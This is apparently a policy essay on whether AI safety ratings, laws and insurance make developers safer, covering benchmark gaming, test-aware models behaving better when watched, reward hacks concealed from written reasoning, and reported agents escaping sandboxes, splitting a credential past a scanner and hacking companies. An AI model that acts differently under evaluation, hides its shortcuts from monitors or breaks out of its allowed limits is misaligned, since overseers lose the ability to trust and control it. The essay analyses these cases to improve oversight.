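The leaderboard cannot have caused these differences, because they existed before it launched on July 29, 2026. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. Anthropic and OpenAI, which did best, were also first and second in the AI Safety Index that month, while xAI was seventh. If the same two companies lead the next round, that alone would not show that the leaderboard put them there.

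The first round supplies a measurement taken before the companies could react, which Raji and Buolamwini lacked for Amazon and Kairos. It also names the companies and gives each a simple, unflattering number, features that helped make *Gender Shades* effective. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes every weakness it found as fixable with defenses that other developers already use, so a company can't easily argue that the problem is unsolved.

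If the price of breaking Google's or xAI's next model rises sharply, the company may have responded to the leaderboard, made an improvement it had already planned, or blocked only the attacks that FAR.AI made public. The attacks FAR.AI kept secret should help test the last explanation. If the new model resists the published attacks but not the secret ones, its developer has probably blocked the published attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

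## When scores improve but safety does not

If xAI blocks only the jailbreaks that FAR.AI published, its score will improve, but someone using a different method can still break its model's safeguards about as easily as before. Selection can't explain the improvement, because the company is the same before and after. It isn't a real incentive effect either, because the model is hardly any safer.

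If safety and the score are on the same scale, any change in one company's score has two parts:

change in score = change in safety + change in (score − safety)

The last term is the score-only improvement. Comparing a company with its own past removes the selection effect but leaves this term in place. Adding a comparison group of unrated companies doesn't help much, because they have no reason to inflate a score that nobody publishes.

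Restaurant inspectors inflated scores by overlooking violations, and hospitals improved theirs by operating on healthier patients. AI developers and their models have other ways to raise scores without improving safety, and some of these involve no dishonesty.

### Effort follows the points

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays for the measured tasks, and time spent on one task leaves less for the others, the worker will neglect the unmeasured ones. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. When the unmeasured work matters enough, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus.

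The same logic applies to a developer that can work on tested safety, t, and untested safety, u. Each unit of either is worth v to the company, perhaps because it prevents lawsuits, and a rating pays an extra b for each unit of tested safety. The cost is ½t² + ½u² + d·t·u, where d measures how far work on one makes the other more expensive, for instance because both need the same engineers. The developer adds each kind of safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

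t + d·u = v + b

u + d·t = v

With v = 3 and d = 0.5, the solutions are:

| Reward for tested safety (b) | Tested safety (t) | Untested safety (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 |

The score doubles, and tested safety does improve. If a unit of either kind of safety prevents the same amount of harm, the total harm prevented rises from 4 to 5, so the rating does some good even though untested safety is neglected. If a unit of untested safety prevents three times as much harm as a unit of tested safety, the total falls from 8 to 7.

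American nursing homes are a precedent. In November 2002, Medicare began publishing ten quality measures for homes nationwide, such as how many residents had pressure sores. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that homes then improved on the published measures and got worse on unpublished ones. But *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care* (Werner, Konetzka and Kruse, 2009) found that unpublished aspects of care improved at high-scoring homes and stayed the same or got worse at low-scoring ones.

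Medicare later added star ratings, which combined government inspections with staffing and quality figures that the nursing homes reported themselves. In *Medicare Star Ratings Allow Nursing Homes to Game the System* (2014), the journalist Katie Thomas looked at more than 50 homes on a federal watch list for poor quality. Nearly two-thirds had four or five stars for their self-reported figures.

In AI, the trade-off can come from training itself as well as from the developer's limited budget. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes recent experiments in which training that improved one desirable property, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A developer that trains hard for a rated property could therefore damage an unrated one, even with unlimited staff.

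### Cars that were clean in the laboratory

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of two Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads. In the laboratory, both had met the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that Volkswagen's software could recognize the official emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. The agency's notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

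The laboratory readings were accurate, because the cars were clean while on the rollers. Only measurements on the road, where the harm happened, exposed the problem. A stricter limit or more frequent laboratory tests would not have done so.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose. An AI model can acquire a similar habit in training without anybody intending it.

### Practicing on the exam questions

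A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring a model's answers. When the prompts are public, a developer can train a model on them or on close copies. The prompts can also end up in the training data by accident, because developers collect much of that data from the internet.

Suppose a model gives safe answers to 60 percent of harmful requests of every kind, so it scores 60 on a 100-question benchmark. The next version is trained on 40 of the benchmark's questions and answers all of them safely. It still answers only 60 percent of the other 60 safely, or 36, so it scores 76. The developer can report a gain of 16 points, although the model's responses to all requests other than those 40 have not changed.

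Outsiders could correct for this if developers disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index did so adequately, not even IBM, which scored highest. This doesn't show that any of them trained on the tests, but without adequate disclosure, customers and regulators can't rule it out.

Benchmark scores also depend heavily on how the tester words the requests. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings under normal use, but Stanford HAI reports that every model tested did worse when the testers used jailbreaks. Developers may have tuned the models to handle ordinary harmful requests, or jailbreaks may be harder to resist, in which case a model developed without any benchmark would do worse too. Either way, a good rating under normal use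 is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from a model.

Companies can also choose which results to publish. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report results on standard tests of ability, but few do so on benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar properties. If developers publish a safety score mainly when it is good, the published average will be too high even if every individual score is accurate.

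### Models that suspect a test

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evaluations cover too few situations, don't represent ordinary use, and are recognizable as tests. A new set of secret questions does not by itself fix any of these problems.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, in 96 percent of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

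Developers have published much lower rates for other models, but the figures are hard to compare. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and found that the model voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. This rate counts only the suspicions that a model writes down, so it will fall if models suspect tests less often or if they stop writing their suspicions down.

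Suspicion would do no harm if it didn't change what the model does. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a small experiment on this, which its author calls very tentative. Two Anthropic models worked on a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. In some runs, an extra line at the start said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model cheated:

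| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34 | 7 |

A rater whose test included the line would report that cheating fell by 46 points between the two versions, but without the line it fell by only 23. If the runs without the line fairly represent ordinary use, half of the reported improvement is real and the other half appears only in the test score. The older model, like a car without Volkswagen's software, behaved about the same with or without the line.

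OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved safely less often in the evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially. True and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

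The models with the largest gaps also most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence, for instance, might ignore a warning that it would follow in real use. This may explain why peralice's extra line affected Fable 5.2 so strongly, since the line mentioned behavior and so hinted at what the test was for.

An evaluation can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, which also makes it difficult to compare scores over time. If the next model is better at guessing what each test measures, its score will rise even if it behaves no better in use. When OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than an earlier model, *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argued that the company should say "better on the evals" if that is what it meant.

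### Pressure on written reasoning

Training can teach a model to avoid detection for the same reason that fines can teach drivers where the speed cameras are. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes an agent that earns a reward for finishing a task and incurs a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

Suppose breaking the rule adds 4 points to the agent's expected reward, and the penalty is 20. If the monitor catches one violation in ten, the expected penalty is only 2 points, so training favors breaking the rule. If the monitor catches three in ten, the expected penalty is 6, and training favors obeying. But training also favors any method of breaking the rule that the monitor catches less often. Baum adds that extra safety training may not solve the problem, because an agent that can distinguish safety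 training from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during safety training.

Baum's argument is theoretical, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a related case. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, Google examined a run that had put direct pressure on that reasoning and tracked how often the model took shortcuts, known as reward hacks.

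During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by words related to hacking, fell by 61 percent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention 11. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end, of which it mentioned about 80 and did not mention 46. Unmentioned hacks would then have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Hacking-related words fell by more than half, so the model was probably also using fewer of them to describe the hacks it still mentioned. A safety team that tracked those words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by the same amount.

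Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. The model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure probably caused the drop in talk. The pressure may not have caused the rise in hacking, which can happen in any training run that rewards hacking. The experiment was small, and Google did not use it for any released model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But a rating scheme that gave points for clean-looking reasoning would encourage developers to apply this kind of pressure.

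### An equivalent of the insurance claim

A telematics insurer can catch this sort of mistake because it counts crashes separately from driving scores. It also receives claims without the driver's cooperation, since anyone whose car the driver has hit has a financial reason to file one.

Reports of AI incidents are the closest thing to insurance claims. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. This rise doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, recorded incidents per use fell by about 22 percent.

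The count also depends on how incidents are collected. The database relies on human editors and favors English-language news and prominent cases. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that searches news in many languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025.

Some incidents stay hidden for months. In May 2026, Google's Gemini got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked into three companies. Google confirmed this in September, after a *Wall Street Journal* investigation (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*). A comparison of developers' public records that summer would have missed it. A company that investigates its own failures and publishes them promptly will look worse than one that keeps quiet, so rating developers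 on incident counts could discourage them from reporting.

Undisclosed tests are easier to arrange. A developer cannot train on questions it has never seen, so a secret test is good at exposing a model that has memorized the public ones. It is less useful against evaluation awareness, because a model can recognize an unfamiliar test, just as Volkswagen's software would have recognized a surprise laboratory test as easily as a scheduled one. The questions may also not stay secret for long, because a tester who runs the model on the developer's servers has to send them there.

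A model's behavior in real use is the most direct evidence of its safety. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose estimating this behavior before release by replaying real conversations with the new model in place of the old one. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the conversations are anonymized and that the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. In trials with GPT-5 models, the method predicted error trends correctly 92 percent of the time. Correct trends help compare one model with the next, but they don't guarantee accurate error rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a supplement to targeted safety tests.

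Even a very large sample of conversations gives little information about rare disasters. If a model does nothing catastrophic in a million randomly chosen conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a billion conversations would include about 3,000 catastrophes.

Somebody also has to notice the bad behavior. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The developer also holds the records, so an outside rater would need either to see private conversations or to trust the company's own count. The factories in Gujarat are a reason not to rely on trust alone.

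For common failures, such as an agent wrongly deleting files, records of real use could be almost as useful to raters as claims are to car insurers, if someone independent can check them. For a rare catastrophe, none of these measures is adequate, so raters will have to keep using tests.

### When preparing for a test helps

Tuning a model to a test can bring real improvement. A learner driver who practices parallel parking only to pass the driving test can still park afterward. In the model with tested and untested safety, the effect on untested safety depends on d, which is negative if work on tested safety makes untested safety easier to improve. With d = −0.5, and v = 1 so that the developer again starts at 2 on both, the same reward of 1.5 raises tested safety to 4 and untested safety to 3.

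OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a possible example. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and its existing evaluations had missed some of the ways the model misbehaved. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the barrier meant to keep it off the open internet, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential in two to get it past the scanner.

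OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. It reports that improving results on these also made the model behave more safely in real use. Part of the work was training the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. Unlike a memorized answer, that skill should also help outside the test.

OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement, and it added a new monitoring system and better tools for users at about the same time, so we can't easily tell how much the evaluations contributed. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access.

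These evaluations had an advantage over a public benchmark because they came from failures in actual work and OpenAI could watch the model at work again afterward. A rating agency that sees only the test results cannot tell whether a model has learned to remember its instructions or to recognize the test.

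## Assessment required by law or priced by insurers

An outside rater can see a developer's records of real use only if the developer agrees, but a government can require access to them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to test AI models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers.

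A law also makes taking part compulsory. Alibaba Cloud could ignore the Future of Life Institute's survey, but it can't ignore the European Commission if it sells an advanced model in Europe. This removes selection at entry, but developers can still reintroduce selection by keeping a model out of a market, delaying its release, training it to just under the size at which the law applies, or choosing the easiest permitted way to comply.

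### What Europe, California and New York require

European law sorts general-purpose AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS. Basic duties on documentation and copyright start at 10^23 operations. From 10^25, a developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can extend the heavier duties to a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

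Signing the Code of Practice changes only how a developer proves that it meets these duties, not the duties themselves. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer that doesn't sign has to comply with the Code's three chapters in another way.

The Act lets developers evaluate their own models, but the Code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified experts. A developer that would rather do its own testing therefore has a reason not to sign the Code, though it must then convince the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

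California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a framework describing their safety standards. Before releasing a model, they must also disclose their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law firm Goodwin (2025) adds that the law requires developers to report critical safety incidents and extends whistleblower protections.

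New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, ended up with the same criteria for developer size. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The final version dropped whistleblower protections.

| Law | Models covered | Who assesses them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, heavier duties | 10^25 operations or more, or chosen by the AI Office | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the Code; the Commission can also test | Restrictions on the model, and a fine of 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
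| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | The developer | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the requirement. Illinois kept it in its law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists these three as the states that had enacted frontier AI laws by October.

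### A plan to publish or a test to pass

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks, but neither requires a model to pass a test. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach, arguing that regulators don't yet know enough to set good rules. If they act early, they may lock in bad ones, but waiting leaves the public exposed. A law that makes companies disclose what they know gives later legislators information they can use to write rules.

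That is a sensible reason to have the law, but not to expect much safer models soon. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and the ones that resembled existing industry practice passed. A speed limit that hardly anybody was exceeding anyway will prevent very few crashes, even if nearly everyone obeys it. High compliance with SB 53 would likewise be weak evidence of an incentive effect.

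Any effect should be largest on companies that used to publish little. xAI, which tied for last in the 2025 Transparency Index, would have to increase its disclosure much more than IBM would to meet the same standard, though this would not necessarily make its models safer.

Penalties for breaking a plan can also affect how companies write it. Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue can publish either a strict plan, which it expects to break one year in five, or a vague plan, which it will almost certainly keep. If the fine is $1 million, the strict plan costs an average of $200,000 a year, too little to matter. If the fine is 3 percent of revenue, or $600 million, the average rises to $120 million a year. The company might then work harder to keep its promises, or it might publish the vague plan. Bigger fines therefore help only if someone also judges whether the plan is good.

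A company can also rewrite its plan, as the leading developers did with their promises to pause. California's law requires a large developer to publish and explain such a change, but does not require it to keep the original promise.

A test that a model must pass before release can reduce harm even if no developer changes its behavior. Suppose ten models are ready for release and two are dangerous. If the test catches both, only the eight safer models are released. The test selects among models rather than among companies, and unlike the selection effect in a voluntary scheme, this selection prevents harm.

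The drawback of a compulsory test is that failing it is very expensive. Suppose a new model would bring in $10 million a day, and the test finds a flaw that would take 30 days to fix properly. Tuning the model to pass would take 5 days and earn the company $250 million more, so the company has a much stronger reason to improve only its score than it would under a published rating. A compulsory test therefore needs to be harder to game.

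### Just under the threshold

CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models had exceeded 10^26 operations by May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. By these estimates, Europe's heavier duties would cover about six times as many models as California's law. The estimates are rough because developers don't usually publish how much computing they used.

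A sharp cutoff gives some developers a reason to stay below it. Suppose a law applies above 10^26 training operations, complying costs $20 million a year, and each 10 percent cut in training reduces a developer's profit by $5 million. A developer planning a model of 1.1 × 10^26 operations can avoid the law by cutting about 10 percent, for a net saving of roughly $15 million. A developer planning 3 × 10^26 would lose about $33 million by cutting two-thirds, so it complies.

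The smaller developer's model is almost as capable as it would have been, and the law no longer applies to it. If that developer was also the less careful of the two, the average safety of the companies covered by the law rises when it leaves the group. A regulator that published only this average would report an improvement that came entirely from the change in which companies were covered.

There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer limiting a model's training to avoid SB 53. The leading companies would have little reason to, because complying costs them less than settling for a weaker model. A dangerous model is more likely to escape the law by accident, since more efficient training may bring it below the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, warned about this in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that, according to Lawfare, would have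 required outside audits, a way to shut models down and liability for catastrophic harm. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still bases its threshold on the amount of computation used in training.

The AI Office can respond to a dangerous small model by designating it, but California has no equivalent power. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions, but under the final version the state's technology department can only recommend that the legislature change them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

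The laws have thresholds for harm as well as for size. The American state laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 didn't cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, said that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

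Developers can also avoid a required assessment by leaving the market. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. That dispute was mainly about data protection rather than the AI Act, but it shows that a large developer will sometimes withhold a model from Europe. If a careless developer stays away, the models on sale in Europe become safer on average and Europeans avoid some everyday harms, but they are no better protected from a cyberattack launched elsewhere with that developer's model.

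### Three bills that could block a model

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models, but none had become law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Who would test the models | What they would have to satisfy |
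|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

The FRONTIER Act would mostly affect the quality of companies' plans. The version introduced in July would require each large developer to have an auditor check that it follows its own framework. The very largest would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework would be adequate if followed. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, likes that it draws on specialists' expertise and competitive incentives.

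Competition among verifiers could improve assessments or weaken them. If developers choose their verifiers, a lenient one may win more business, as lenient auditors did under Gujarat's old system. The effect would depend heavily on whether the Commerce Department, which would write the licensing rules, revoked the licenses of verifiers that missed obvious problems.

The July version also defined serious incidents more broadly. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the definition included loss of control over a model. It also included a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception greatly increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to look for it. Companies would have to report such events even if nobody had been hurt, which would begin to fill the gap in the incident records.

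The MONITOR Act would most affect when developers release models. A developer close to the standard would probably spend extra weeks on whatever the verifier measures. One far below it would have to make large improvements or keep the model off the market. A developer well above the standard would have little reason to do more unless its customers wanted it to.

A rule about release does not prevent harm from a model that is still inside the company, so the SAFE AI Act would require tests before a developer uses a model internally. Unlike the other two bills, it would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. It is therefore the only one of the three likely to slow the leading developers directly, rather than mainly holding back the careless ones.

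The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Liability doesn't depend on passing a test, so a company can't reduce it by fooling an evaluator. But it only works if victims can trace the harm to the model and the company has enough money to pay.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The delay would give companies time to prepare, but it could also encourage them to release models sooner, depending on how the final text treats models already in use.

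In the meantime, the White House is relying on an agreement that *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will hire outside safety auditors by December 31. If companies can choose their auditors and decide what the auditors see, the audits will have the same weakness as the voluntary schemes.

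Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made this objection in a September letter to the Senate, arguing that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. The group asked for compulsory, independent audits. Two of the raters, the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, also signed the letter.

### What the laws have changed so far

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, had found the office very cooperative until then. The requests to developers of the most advanced models also covered their additional duties. The office also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

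By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This is some progress since July, when Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported.

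The AI Office may struggle to do much testing of its own. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even if the unit covered only the roughly 18 models that Epoch AI had counted above 10^25 operations in May, it would have about two people for each. It will probably have to concentrate on a few models and rely on the developers' documents for the rest.

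Questions and requests are evidence of enforcement, but they don't show that models have become safer. The best sign that developers responded is that they issued new and updated safety frameworks before the European and American deadlines, but these may describe what the developers were already doing.

No study seems to have examined whether SB 53 or the AI Act has reduced incidents, changed how developers test their models or delayed any release. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the Commission's powers for about four months, so a convincing study would have been hard to finish.

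### What AI insurers sell

A telematics insurer risks its own money on its assessment of drivers, because it pays for their crashes if it misjudges them. No AI rater or regulator does this, but some people hope that insurers will do it for AI.

Most early AI insurance products are for businesses that use AI rather than the companies that train the largest models. The German insurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool before offering cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup that launched the same year, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits of compliance with it.

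Other insurers have tried to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses for 2026 that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability insurance.

In the specialized products, an assessment can decide whether a customer gets cover and on what terms. But no public data seem to show how much a better audit lowers the premium, or whether customers with good audits make fewer claims. Until someone links AI audits to later claims, as Jin and Vasserman did with driving scores, insurers that give discounts for good audits are guessing that those customers are less risky.

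Companies can also get certified without buying insurance. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, certifies that an organization has a system for managing its AI. An auditor checks the organization's processes but doesn't measure how often its model makes errors, such as deleting the wrong file. The certificate is therefore more like the safety frameworks California requires than a device that records how someone drives.

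### Would insurers reward safety?

The argument for having insurers price AI risk is quite strong for ordinary failures. A company that uses an AI agent for customer service may have to pay when the agent gives bad advice or leaks private data. An insurer that covers many such companies can learn which precautions prevent claims and charge less to companies that take them. It can also reward every improvement, rather than only passing an assessment, and adjust its prices as claims arrive.

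Insurance also creates moral hazard, which telematics reduces by letting the insurer see how people drive. An AI insurer would similarly need to see how its customers use their agents after the policy starts, because an earlier audit can't show whether a customer later switches off a safeguard.

The lack of claims is a much bigger problem when an insurer covers a few leading developers than when it covers thousands of business customers. Suppose well-audited companies have a 2 percent chance of a claim each year and poorly audited ones have a 3 percent chance. By a standard calculation, an insurer would need about 3,800 company-years of data on each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It could collect that much in one year from 7,600 business customers split evenly between the groups, but it would need more than 750 years with ten leading developers, five in each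 group.

AI claims may also arrive at the same time. If 1,000 drivers each have a 1 percent chance of a crash each year, an insurer can expect about ten crashes a year and will rarely see more than 20. If 1,000 companies use the same model and a single hidden flaw causes every failure, their insurer might have no claims in 99 years and 1,000 claims in the other one. The average is the same, but the second insurer needs far more money in reserve and learns almost nothing about the risk during the years without claims.

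The first customers will also be volunteers, so low claims could reflect which developers chose to buy insurance rather than any effect of the audit. The insurer can profit from advantageous selection alone if it charges careful customers the right price, so its profits would not show that insurance makes AI safer.

The law requires most drivers to carry liability insurance, and legislators could require it of AI developers as well. That would cover developers who wouldn't buy insurance voluntarily, but the premium would not reflect the whole risk. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, an average loss of $100 million a year. Halving that chance is worth $50 million a year to society. If the law requires $500 million of cover, the insurer's expected payout falls only from $500,000 to $250,000 a year, so it could offer a discount of about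 $250,000 for a precaution worth 200 times as much.

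## How to test whether an AI rating changes behavior

An insurer with ten leading developers as customers would need centuries of claims to learn whether those with better audit results cause less harm. A rating body or regulator could learn something much sooner by deciding in advance whom to audit and what to announce, and by measuring every developer before it starts. But the small number of developers would still limit what it could learn.

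### Three out of five

Suppose a regulator draws lots to choose three of five developers for an audit. A year later, an independent tester checks how far each developer's dangerous failures have fallen. The numbers are invented:

| Developer | Audited? | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 9 |
| B | Yes | 7 |
| C | Yes | 6 |
| D | No | 3 |
| E | No | 1 |

The audited developers improved by 7.3 on average and the others by 2, a difference of 5.3. If the audits had no effect, each developer would have had the same result whether or not it was audited. The draw could have picked any of ten groups of three from the five developers, all equally likely, and only the group it did pick, ABC, gives a difference as large as 5.3. So if the audits did nothing, the regulator had a 1 in 10 chance of seeing a difference this large.

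Statisticians call this chance the p-value, and by convention they want it below 0.05 before they dismiss luck. Here it is 0.10, the lowest value possible with only ten possible draws, because the audited developers had the three best results. It would still be 0.10 if A's failures had fallen by 900 instead of 9, and running a million more prompts on each model wouldn't lower it.

For k developers chosen from n, the number of possible draws is n! / (k! × (n − k)!), where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The lowest possible p-value is 1 divided by that number:

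| Developers | Audited | Possible draws | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 9 | 4 | 126 | 0.008 |

With nine developers, as in the AI Safety Index, the method becomes usable, but the audited developers must take nearly all the top places. Suppose the tester ranks the nine by improvement, and the four audited developers come first, second, third and sixth. Four of the 126 possible draws would do at least that well, so the p-value is 0.03. If the last of the four comes seventh instead, the p-value is 0.056, just over the 0.05 limit.

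This is a permutation test, also called a randomization test. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) notes that it is valid even when only one unit is treated, although with one treated developer out of nine the p-value could never fall below 0.11. It tests only whether the audits affected anybody, which *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out may be less interesting than whether the average effect is zero. Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters*, adapted the method to questions like that, but recommends at least four treated groups and about as many untreated ones. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) also warns that these tests perform poorly in regressions when the treated groups are systematically larger or smaller than average, as they would be if the random draw picked three very large developers and left two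 startups.

Drawing lots is essential to the test. The five developers that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five of nine places, which a random draw would produce only once in 126 tries. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but because the developers chose whether to answer, the result could come from selection, incentive or both.

An easy improvement is to draw lots again for each round. Drawing three of the five developers twice gives 10 × 10 = 100 possible outcomes, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.01. But if the first audit has lasting effects, the second round will understate the effect of auditing, because some of its "unaudited" developers will have been audited in the first round.

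### Announce half, score everything

A rater can largely avoid the shortage of developers by randomizing the indicators instead. The study would have five steps:

1. Write 40 indicators and sort them into 20 pairs, each with a similar topic and difficulty.
2. Score every developer on all 40, without telling the developers what is on the list.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, announce the winner and keep the other indicator secret. Leave a copy of the secret list with an outsider, so that nobody can change it later.
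4. After a year, have people who don't know which indicators were public score all 40 again.
5. For each developer, subtract the improvement on the secret indicators from the improvement on the announced ones.

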